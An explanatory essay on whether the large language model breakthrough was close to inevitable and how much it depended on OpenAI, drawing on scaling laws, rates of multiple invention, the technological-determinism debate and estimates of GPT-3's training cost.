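# Was the large language model breakthrough close to inevitable, and did it depend on OpenAI?

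## What a GPT-style language model is and what the breakthrough was

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on an LLM, as do its competitors. In 2018 language models were a research tool that specialists adapted to one narrow job at a time. By the end of 2022 the models were writing essays, answering questions and holding conversations with the public. OpenAI was the first to show these abilities at scale and the first to release a mass-market chatbot. Some people think another laboratory would soon have done the same, because the necessary computing power and knowledge already existed. Others think OpenAI's choices determined when the technology arrived and what form it took.

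### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and estimates how likely each word is to come next. Given "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", it might assign 70% to "tea", 20% to "coffee", and the remaining 10% to thousands of other words. To write, a program picks a word from this list, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one of GPT-3's tokens covers about 0.7 of a word on average), but the difference rarely matters.

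The model is trained on text in which the next word is already known. Suppose that word is "coffee" and the model gave it a probability of 20%. The training program measures the model's error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is −ln(0.20), or about 1.6. Had the model given "coffee" 40%, the loss would have been about 0.9, and lower is better. The program then slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to more text. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so almost any writing can be used for training. Grammar alone does not get the loss very low, because completing a sentence such as "The capital of Mongolia is" requires the network to have stored a fact.

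Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses general text and comes before any adaptation to a task. A GPT-style model is an LLM that is pretrained to predict the next word and then used for many different tasks. (GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer.) The older way to adapt such a model to a task is fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on examples of that task, which changes the parameters again.

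### The transformer

The transformer, the network design behind these models, came from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for machine translation. Most established translation systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, so each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all positions at once, using an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. This lets the position after "a cup of" draw directly on "kettle", however many words lie between. GPT-style models add a mask that blocks everything to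 the right of each position, because otherwise the network could look up the word it is supposed to predict.

The gain was mostly in speed. A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as the text has words, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips researchers use to train neural networks, do thousands of calculations at once, and a transformer can make good use of this. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the standard translation score.

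### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training a transformer takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating the corrections afterwards takes about four more FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performs a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to do that.

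What did a lab get for spending more? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and plotted the loss of each on text it had not seen. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to a straight line. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, one that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. With N for the number of parameters and enough training data, their formula was

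L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%. Similar formulas held for data and compute. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11% if the lab divides the compute well between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model, with only a modest increase in text, and OpenAI designed GPT-3 accordingly.

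The returns were slow but regular, so a lab could train small models cheaply, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a larger model before deciding whether to pay for it. The scaling bet is to spend heavily on a much larger model based on such an estimate.

It was still a bet. A trend that fits existing models may not hold for larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of it in the range they studied. The formula also predicts only average loss over a body of text, not which tasks a model with that loss will be able to do.

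### Three events with one name

| Date | System | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | A network design for translation that trains in parallel |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Next-word pretraining of a transformer, then fine-tuning; about 0.1 billion parameters |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | Pretraining by filling in hidden words, then fine-tuning; up to 0.34 billion parameters |
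| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Coherent paragraphs, and weak results on tasks without fine-tuning; 1.5 billion parameters |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | New tasks from a few examples in the prompt; 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | A chatbot for the general public |

"The breakthrough" can mean the pretraining recipe of 2018, GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from its prompt, or the popular success of ChatGPT. The recipe required an idea and a moderate amount of computing. GPT-3 required a very large training run and somebody willing to pay for it. ChatGPT also required a decision to release a chatbot to the public. Because these requirements differed, the three events may not have been equally inevitable. Someone could consistently believe that the recipe was bound to appear within months and that the chatbot was not.

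### The recipe of 2018

Before 2018, researchers usually built a language system by collecting labelled examples of one task and training a network on them, often one designed for that task. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each of 12 tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The architecture hardly changed between tasks. Three passes through the labelled examples were enough for most tasks, and the model set new records on 9 of them. Other researchers had already pretrained and fine-tuned recurrent language models before GPT-1.

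Four months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google published *BERT*, which kept the two stages but changed the training task. Their program hid 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. They considered left-to-right prediction a handicap for understanding a sentence, and test scores at the time supported this view. On a standard set of language tasks, a version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 averaged 79.6 against GPT-1's 75.1, and a larger version averaged 82.1. A left-to-right model has a different advantage in that it can write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. BERT broadly shares the recipe, but it is not a GPT-style model.

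Both systems needed labelled examples, typically thousands, and a separate round of fine-tuning for each new task, so a user could not simply ask for what they wanted.

### What GPT-3 demonstrated

GPT-2 gave a first hint of a way around this. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a model with more than ten times the parameters of GPT-1, trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. With a suitable prompt, it attempted translation, summarization and question answering without fine-tuning, but did them badly. It correctly answered about 4% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test.

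Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design but made the model, GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger. By their count, training it took almost 600 times the compute of the larger BERT model. They then tested it without fine-tuning. In their few-shot condition, the prompt contains a handful of worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's parameters don't change during this process, so whatever it picks up about the task comes from the prompt.

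Arithmetic, which no one had trained the models to do, shows the effect best. The researchers generated 2,000 random problems of each type, put some solved problems of the same type in the prompt, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 100%. The next largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, scored about half, although it had trained on the same number of tokens. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 80.2% and the smaller model scored less than 10%.

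To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests calculation rather than recall. The search covered only three-digit problems. There are just 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, so memory could have helped more with those, and the 80.2% score on three-digit sums is probably better evidence of calculation than the perfect score on two-digit sums. Accuracy dropped quickly on longer numbers, to about 25% with four digits and about 10% with five.

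Arithmetic is also an extreme case. On most tasks, performance rose fairly smoothly with model size, without a sudden jump at the top. GPT-3 did not overtake specialised systems everywhere. With examples in its prompt, it scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, far above GPT-2 but below the 36.6% of a much smaller, fine-tuned Google model. It also did poorly on some tests of whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues had shown that a single pretrained network could perform passably on a wide range of tasks, including some invented to test it, and that this ability grew with scale.

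GPT-3's loss stayed close to the scaling law's prediction over another two orders of magnitude of compute, but no such law had predicted that the model could do arithmetic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who discussed GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

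### From GPT-3 to a chatbot

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it was trained to continue text, and a helpful answer is only one way a text can continue after a question. Users had to write their prompts with some care to get what they wanted.

The remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers from a pretrained model, and a second network learns from the rankings to score answers as those people would. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well.

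In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked the model's attempts. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the original GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, so part of the gain came from saving users the work of prompting. These figures measure what people preferred, and the small model had not become more knowledgeable than the large one. InstructGPT still produced made-up facts and sometimes accepted false premises in questions.

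Ouyang and colleagues published their paper in March 2022, when people used OpenAI's models mainly through an interface for software developers and its test page. Only about 8% of the requests in one of their training sets were for chat. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser talk to a model of this kind.

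## What "close to inevitable" means and how often inventions are made more than once

Someone who calls the language model breakthrough close to inevitable may mean that some laboratory would eventually have built such systems, that one would have done so within a few years of the actual dates, or that the systems would also have taken the same form, with GPT-style models behind a chatbot open to anyone. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is quite different.

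The claim that someone would eventually have built a large language model is the easiest to defend, because no date can refute it. It also settles very little about OpenAI, since that dispute is about a much shorter period. Only about four and a half years separate GPT-1 from ChatGPT, so a delay of two or three years would have changed this story a great deal, even though it is tiny in the history of technology.

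The technology could have arrived at about the same time in a different form. If Google had trained a model as capable as GPT-3 in 2021 and used it only to improve its search results, the public would still have had no chatbot. Labs might also have reached similar abilities with another method, such as an extension of BERT's method of filling in hidden words.

To be testable, a claim that the breakthrough was close to inevitable has to specify an event, a deadline, a probability and what is changed about history. One such claim is that if nobody had founded OpenAI, there would have been at least a 90% chance of another lab training a next-word predictor with as much compute as GPT-3 by May 2023, three years after GPT-3. The 90% and the three years are arbitrary.

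### What to remove from history

A counterfactual delay is how much later something would have happened without a given actor or event. Its length depends heavily on which actor or event is removed.

| Case | What is missing | What remains | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paper | The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 | OpenAI, its staff and everything it had published before | How much rivals learned from seeing the scaling bet pay off |
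| No OpenAI | The company, from its founding onwards | Its researchers, who work at other labs | The effect of the company's money, priorities and appetite for risk |
| No team | The company and its researchers | Everyone else in the field | The effect of the organisation and the people together |

The no-paper case is the smallest change. Rivals in 2020 would still have known about GPT-2 and the scaling laws, and would have lacked only the demonstration that a model a hundred times larger could pick up new tasks from its prompt. (OpenAI also let software developers use GPT-3, so the case only makes sense if rivals do not learn of the results that way either.)

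If OpenAI had never existed, GPT-1, GPT-2 and the scaling-law paper would not have appeared, at least in the form and at the time the company published them. The same researchers might have done similar work at Google or a university, but they would have needed an employer willing to pay for it. The work could have come much later if no employer was willing, or earlier if a richer one had hired them. In the no-team case, somebody else would also have needed to come up with the ideas.

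Two people can agree on every fact about the period and still disagree about whether OpenAI mattered, because they imagine its absence differently. One may assume its researchers would have worked at Google instead, while the other removes the researchers as well as the company.

The removals also affect what counts as evidence. A lab that trained a large model in 2021 had probably read the GPT-3 paper, so its speed is mostly evidence of how long it takes to follow a published example. Multiple discovery means that two or more parties reach the same idea independently, and copying can easily look like it. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Brian Potter, 2025) gives the example of vulcanised rubber. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for making it, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how Goodyear had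 made it, so he might never have begun without Goodyear.

### A simple model of rival labs

Suppose that n rival labs could each make a given breakthrough, and that each has a chance h of succeeding in any one year. A lab fails in a given year with probability 1 − h. If the labs' chances are independent, the probability that nobody succeeds in T years is

(1 − h)^(nT)

If five rivals each had a 20% chance of succeeding in any given year, the probability that all five would fail for two years would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. There would therefore be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded in that time, and about half the time the first success would come within seven and a half months. These inputs are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real ones.

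Each lab in this example has a 64% chance of failing over two years. But inevitability requires only one lab in the group to succeed, so showing that Google, for example, was unlikely to make the breakthrough by some date is a weak objection.

The weak point is independence. Researchers at competing labs went to the same universities, read the same papers and compare their systems on the same tests, so if one lab overlooks an idea, the others may well overlook it for the same reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance (also invented) that all the rivals share a blind spot that lasts for the full two years. The probability that nobody succeeds becomes

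0.30 + 0.70 × 0.11 ≈ 0.38

and adding more labs does surprisingly little to reduce it.

| Rival labs | Nobody succeeds in two years, independent labs | Nobody succeeds in two years, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 11% | 38% |
| 10 | 1% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 30% |

If labs are independent, doubling their number from five to ten nearly eliminates the risk that all of them fail. If they might all share the blind spot, the risk falls only from 38% to 31%, and no number of labs can bring it below 30%. The number of well-funded competitors is therefore weaker evidence of inevitability than it seems, and it matters less than whether they had a common reason not to try.

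Blind spots of this kind do occur and can last a long time. Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, another of Potter's posts, gives the example of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Physicists had known about stimulated emission, the effect behind it, for more than 30 years, and engineers were familiar with feedback oscillators, when Charles Townes combined the two in 1951. Potter takes his explanation from historian Joan Bromberg, who thinks American physicists and engineers did not yet know enough about each other's fields for the combination to seem natural.

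With language models, labs could as easily have shared a reasonable belief as a mistake. Devlin and colleagues thought in 2018 that left-to-right prediction was a handicap, and the test scores of the time supported them. Labs might also have all seen the idea and declined to pay for it, and the calculation is the same in each case.

Most blind spots end sooner or later, so they matter much more to the claim that something would have happened within a few years than to the claim that it would have happened eventually. A public success can end a blind spot at every lab at once. If the GPT-3 paper did that, then without it there would have been a real delay, even with many capable rivals.

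The model also holds h constant. If the necessary computing gets cheaper every year, each lab's chance of success should rise with time, which would make very long delays less likely than the formula implies.

### Why lists of famous cases give no rate

Historical evidence might replace some of these invented numbers. The best-known evidence consists of lists of discoveries made more than once. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases and wrote, as Heleo quotes them, that it "could be extended considerably by further research". Robert Merton, another sociologist, found 261 cases in 1961 and observed that people had been rediscovering the phenomenon of multiple discovery itself since at least the early 19th century. The standard examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which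 representatives of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office on the same day in 1876.

The lists prove that independent discovery happens, but we can't use them to calculate how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. Ogburn and Thomas could have drawn the same list of 148 cases from 200 discoveries, a rate of 74%, or from 100,000, a rate of about 0.15%. Matt Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on the subject, and then looks for studies that started from a more complete set of discoveries.

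### Rates from papers and patents

In the spring of 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Clancy reports that 63% said this had happened at least once. Scientists work on many projects over a career, so the rate per project is much lower. Only 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through that project, and doubles the figure to roughly 2.5% per project.

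Structural biology has a better record. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and submit their models to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them confidential until the paper comes out. Using submissions from 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found that multiple teams had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. This is a census of one narrow field, but it agrees well with what Hagstrom's scientists reported from memory half a century earlier.

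Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the about 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years and gets 0.02%, even when counting every decision as a true case of independent invention. This rate leaves out inventors who found an existing patent and gave up before applying.

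That last problem affects all these studies to some extent. They measure how often two parties reach the same result at about the same time, while the question about OpenAI is whether anyone else would have reached it later. Publishing a discovery removes most of the evidence about this, because people who could have made it learn of it and work on something else. Clancy tried to estimate later reinvention from patent applications that examiners rejected because an older patent already covered the idea. His upper estimate was 8% of patents over a decade, but he puts little weight on it. Some of the rejected applicants may have copied the idea.

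He also uses the rates for papers to estimate roughly how likely a typical result is to remain unpublished for 20 years if the first researcher drops the idea. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else publishes the same result in that year. If the yearly chance stays the same, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% chance covers both years, the probability is between 74% and 82%.

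### Ideas that look important beforehand

Several teams seem more likely to make the same discovery when the problem is important, so the rate for a typical paper may be too low for large language models. Hill and Stein estimated how much attention a protein's structure would attract, using only facts scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether humans have the protein and how many papers already existed about it. More teams worked on the more promising proteins. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers also received more citations, 26 over five years compared with 17 for the rest.

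Clancy therefore supposes that an important idea might have a 10% chance each year of being found by someone else. The probability that nobody else finds it in 20 years is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement. It covers the whole world, so it corresponds to the combined chance of all the rival labs in the model above, not to each lab's chance.

The chance of an invention depends heavily on whether we mean "eventually" or "soon". At 10% a year, an idea has an 88% chance of turning up within 20 years but only a 27% chance within three. To make it 90% likely within three years, the combined chance would have to be about 54% a year. The five invented labs, with 20% each, have a combined chance of 67%. None of the rates in Clancy's review is anywhere near that high, so someone who thinks GPT-3 was at most two or three years ahead of its time cannot support that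 view with the general history of science. They need evidence about particular labs, such as what they had already built and were prepared to spend.

Potter's count of major inventions gives the inevitability view more support. He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept about 190 from the years 1800 to 1970. For each, he looked for other people who had plausibly worked on it independently. He counted successes, near-successes, serious attempts to build the invention even if they failed, and descriptions that included a mechanism that could have worked. He found at least one for 105 inventions, or 55%. For 72 inventions, or 38% of the full set, there were several successes or near-successes. The proportions did not change much over time or differ much between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

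The 38% figure is more useful here because the wider count includes Julius Lilienfeld, who patented an idea for a transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day. His patent is evidence that more than one person could have the idea, but it would not have given anyone a transistor. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams produce almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, but Potter's count is well below that.

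Potter's count is biased in both directions. He had to judge whether many of the efforts were independent, and he says he will have got some of them wrong. His list also leaves out any invention that the world missed. But some inventions on it may have had only one inventor because his success discouraged everyone else. The count also does not measure how far apart in time the efforts were. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States, so a practical machine took decades even with many people working on it.

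Clancy ends his review with a distinction that is probably the most useful one for the years from 2018 to 2022. If people can see in advance that an idea will be important, many of them will pursue it, and losing one matters little. Discoveries are fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are working on them and, if one gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries. Potter doubts that this is a serious risk, because his list includes inventions such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later, and the overall rate of multiple invention was still high. But he calls this evidence weak because he did not separate the two groups.

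GPT-3 does not fit neatly into either group. A research manager deciding whether to pay for the training run knew from the scaling laws roughly how far the loss would fall, but had to guess what the lower loss would enable the model to do.

### The argument that technology is predetermined

*The future of AI is already written* (Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, October 2025) argues that economics and physics have already fixed the path of technology. If so, it hardly matters how often inventions are made more than once or whether rival labs exist. The paper claims that people's choices barely affect which technologies humanity develops, the order in which they arrive or the form they take. It applies this to the automation of all human work, which it presents as both inevitable and desirable.

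They have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, sells automation and describes its goal as fully automating the economy, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Luke Drago, who published a reply three weeks later, *Technocalvinism* (2025), has an opposing interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI that works on behalf of individual users. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check each premise.

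The determinist argument begins with the fact that every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the telescope before learning to grind lenses. Drago accepts this but denies that it fixes the order in which everything else is developed. Once the internet exists, for instance, engineers can work on defending computers before or after they work on attacking them. Language models fit his point fairly well. GPT-1 needed the transformer, but a lab that had the transformer could have tried filling in gaps in text before predicting the next word.

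Barnett and colleagues also claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and usually in several places. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues cite Merton's view that independent multiple discovery is "the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. They also include an estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

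Drago agrees that many people tend to notice the same new possibility. But the rates in Clancy's review are hard to reconcile with Merton's "dominant pattern", except perhaps for the most important discoveries. Even for major inventions, Potter found no second success or near-success in most cases.

Potter's later work gives Barnett and colleagues some support on speed. For Construction Physics, he asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, how much earlier a skilled and well-equipped team could have built each of the 190 inventions he studied. The model gave date ranges for 166 of them, and Potter describes the typical wait as "mostly not very long". He checked the factual claims in 20 of the answers and found about 97% of those claims accurate. This suggests the names and dates are mostly reliable, but whether a team could have built something ten years earlier is a matter of judgement that checking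 dates cannot settle.

The next premise is that isolated societies converge on similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years but also had irrigation, currency, street grids, professional armies and the number zero. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

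They include the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented, and Drago focuses on this example. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people could have pushed handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. Either way, a known and useful idea went largely unused for centuries. This is stronger evidence against the claim that inventions follow quickly than against the claim that they come eventually, since carts did reach Mexico in the end.

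Modern science is a closer comparison than Cortés. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied what happened when the First World War divided researchers into two camps. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. As Clancy describes their results, the titles of papers from the two camps grew less alike until the war ended. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

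Separated groups do seem to diverge, at least in their choice of topics. Clancy suspects that such groups are more likely to reach the same main results than the same details, but he could not find a study that tests this. If he is right, other labs might well have developed large language models but made quite different choices about how to train and offer them.

The last premise is about attempts to control a technology. Societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues argue that restrictions fail when the technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else provides. Their examples include nuclear weapons, the printing press, and strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s. They treat human cloning as a real but weak exception, because its benefits would take many decades to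 appear.

Drago answers that this is narrower than their original claim, since it covers only technologies that confer a decisive advantage, not every technology for which the conditions are right. He also considers the claim unfalsifiable. If a possible technology fails to appear, defenders of the claim can always say that the advantage must not have been decisive or that we haven't waited long enough. This seems right as a criticism of the general thesis, but a claim that one kind of system will appear by a set date can be falsified.

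Some of Drago's other arguments are weaker. He points out that Mechanize is recruiting, and says that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. But Barnett and colleagues say openly that the choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and hiring people to hasten it is consistent with that. Automation could also be inevitable and still be bad. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply, accepts technological determinism and treats it as a reason for alarm, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may not look after them.

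Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it. The concession about delay matters more for judging OpenAI's role, because a person could accept the whole comparison and still believe that large language models would have come ten years later without OpenAI. Apart from the remark about GPT-4's computing, hardly anything in the essay helps to judge whether there would have been a delay of a few years.

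Drago describes three decisions from the period. Google published the transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, he says, most people inside the company did not think it would succeed. He believes that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He does not explain how he arrives at decades, and he would need to show that nobody else would have made similar choices soon afterwards. Publishing the transformer paper was also Google's decision, so the paper would have existed without OpenAI.

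ChatGPT is probably Clancy's best example. If even the people who built it did not expect it to be popular, other labs had little reason to rush out their own chatbots, and its success was the kind of discovery he considers easiest to miss.

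## Whether cheaper and larger computing made the breakthrough likely

Few people foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, but it was obvious that computing was getting cheaper. People who think the breakthrough was close to inevitable can argue that by about 2020 many companies could afford a training run of GPT-3's size, and the price was still falling, so someone else would soon have done it if OpenAI had not.

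The argument depends on the assumptions that the run had become affordable and that somebody soon attempts whatever is affordable. Cost estimates support the first assumption fairly well, but the second is much harder to defend.

### What GPT-3 cost

OpenAI did not publish what it paid, so all the figures are outside estimates. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. He estimates that OPT-175B, the copy of GPT-3 that Meta published two years later, cost about $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), roughly a seventh as much.

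To see where such a saving can come from, it helps to know how the cost breaks down:

cost = training compute / (peak speed of a chip × utilisation) × price of chip time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training program achieves in practice. Chips lose the rest to waiting for data and for each other. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second at the precision that suits this work. At 40% utilisation, one A100 would need about 2.5 billion seconds, or 690,000 hours, to perform GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At $2.50 an hour that comes to about $1.7 million. (The 40% and the $2.50 are only illustrative.)

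OpenAI had used an older Nvidia chip, the V100. Cottier says the A100 can be up to six times as efficient, so the new chip could explain most of the sevenfold saving. He attributes the rest to published know-how and free software, which make it easier to split a large model across many chips and keep them all busy.

Cottier's cost estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B when he includes experiments and failed attempts. He thinks money can partly replace skill. With about $10 million for computing in 2022, a lab could have reproduced GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of experience between them in training models of at least a billion parameters. With about $2 million, it would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven AI labs had.

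Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated a much lower cost of about $4 million for the hardware in GPT-3's entire development. Part of the difference is due to accounting, because Cottier's earlier estimates start from the price of renting chips, while the later study counts only the value that chips lose while a lab uses them. It assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because better ones come out, so a month of use costs only 2% or 3% of the purchase price. But estimates based on rental prices were only about twice as high on average, which leaves most of the twelvefold gap unexplained. The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than any single estimate.

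How the cost is counted matters because a lab needs the chips before it can start training. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as the value the hardware loses in training. For GPT-4, the figures are $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million in lost value. A company like Google, which already had large data centres, could therefore have trained GPT-3 for a few million dollars. A company without suitable chips would have had to rent or borrow many of them, all in one place.

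### The same run in 2015 and 2010

Chip prices give a rough idea of how long the run had been within reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Going backwards, the cost of a fixed amount of arithmetic rises by the same factor for each year:

2015: $12 million × 1.49⁵ ≈ $88 million

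2010: $12 million × 1.49¹⁰ ≈ $650 million

| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | GPT-3's final run in 2015 | GPT-3's final run in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | $56 million | $260 million |
| 49% | $88 million | $650 million |
| 66% | $150 million | $1.9 billion |

Applying a rate from 2023–2025 to the decade before 2020 is a stretch, but a comparison over a longer period supports it. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year. Cottier and colleagues use a slower rate, equivalent to 38% a year, because they leave out one-off gains from calculating with fewer digits. Their rate gives $60 million for 2015 and $300 million for 2010.

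Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. In Epoch AI's data, it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. For this reason alone, an estimate for any particular year could be well off. The starting figure of $12 million is uncertain too, and Epoch AI's prices cover chips but not the servers and networks around them. The 2010 figure is the least reliable because the comparison with the P100 only goes back to 2016.

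In 2010 the limited speed of computers was as much of a problem as their price. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million, was the world's most powerful computer from 2004 to 2008. According to the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, it could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by November 2005. At that speed, it would have needed 35 years to train GPT-3.

The first part of the argument holds up because computing became much more affordable between 2010 and 2020, even allowing for large errors in the estimates. In 2010, the computation for GPT-3 would probably have cost as much as one or more of the world's best supercomputers. A few very rich companies could have paid for it in 2015, and many could by 2020.

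### Whether suitable chips were an accident

These prices fell because of GPUs, which companies originally developed for graphics. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. If AI depended on such a lottery, it is hard to call its arrival inevitable.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary methods, including backpropagation, which calculates how to correct each parameter. They had invented it in 1963 and reinvented it twice since. But ordinary processors are designed to carry out complicated instructions in sequence, while a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications at once. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could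 not cover their costs. The manufacturer Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its initial American defence funding ran out.

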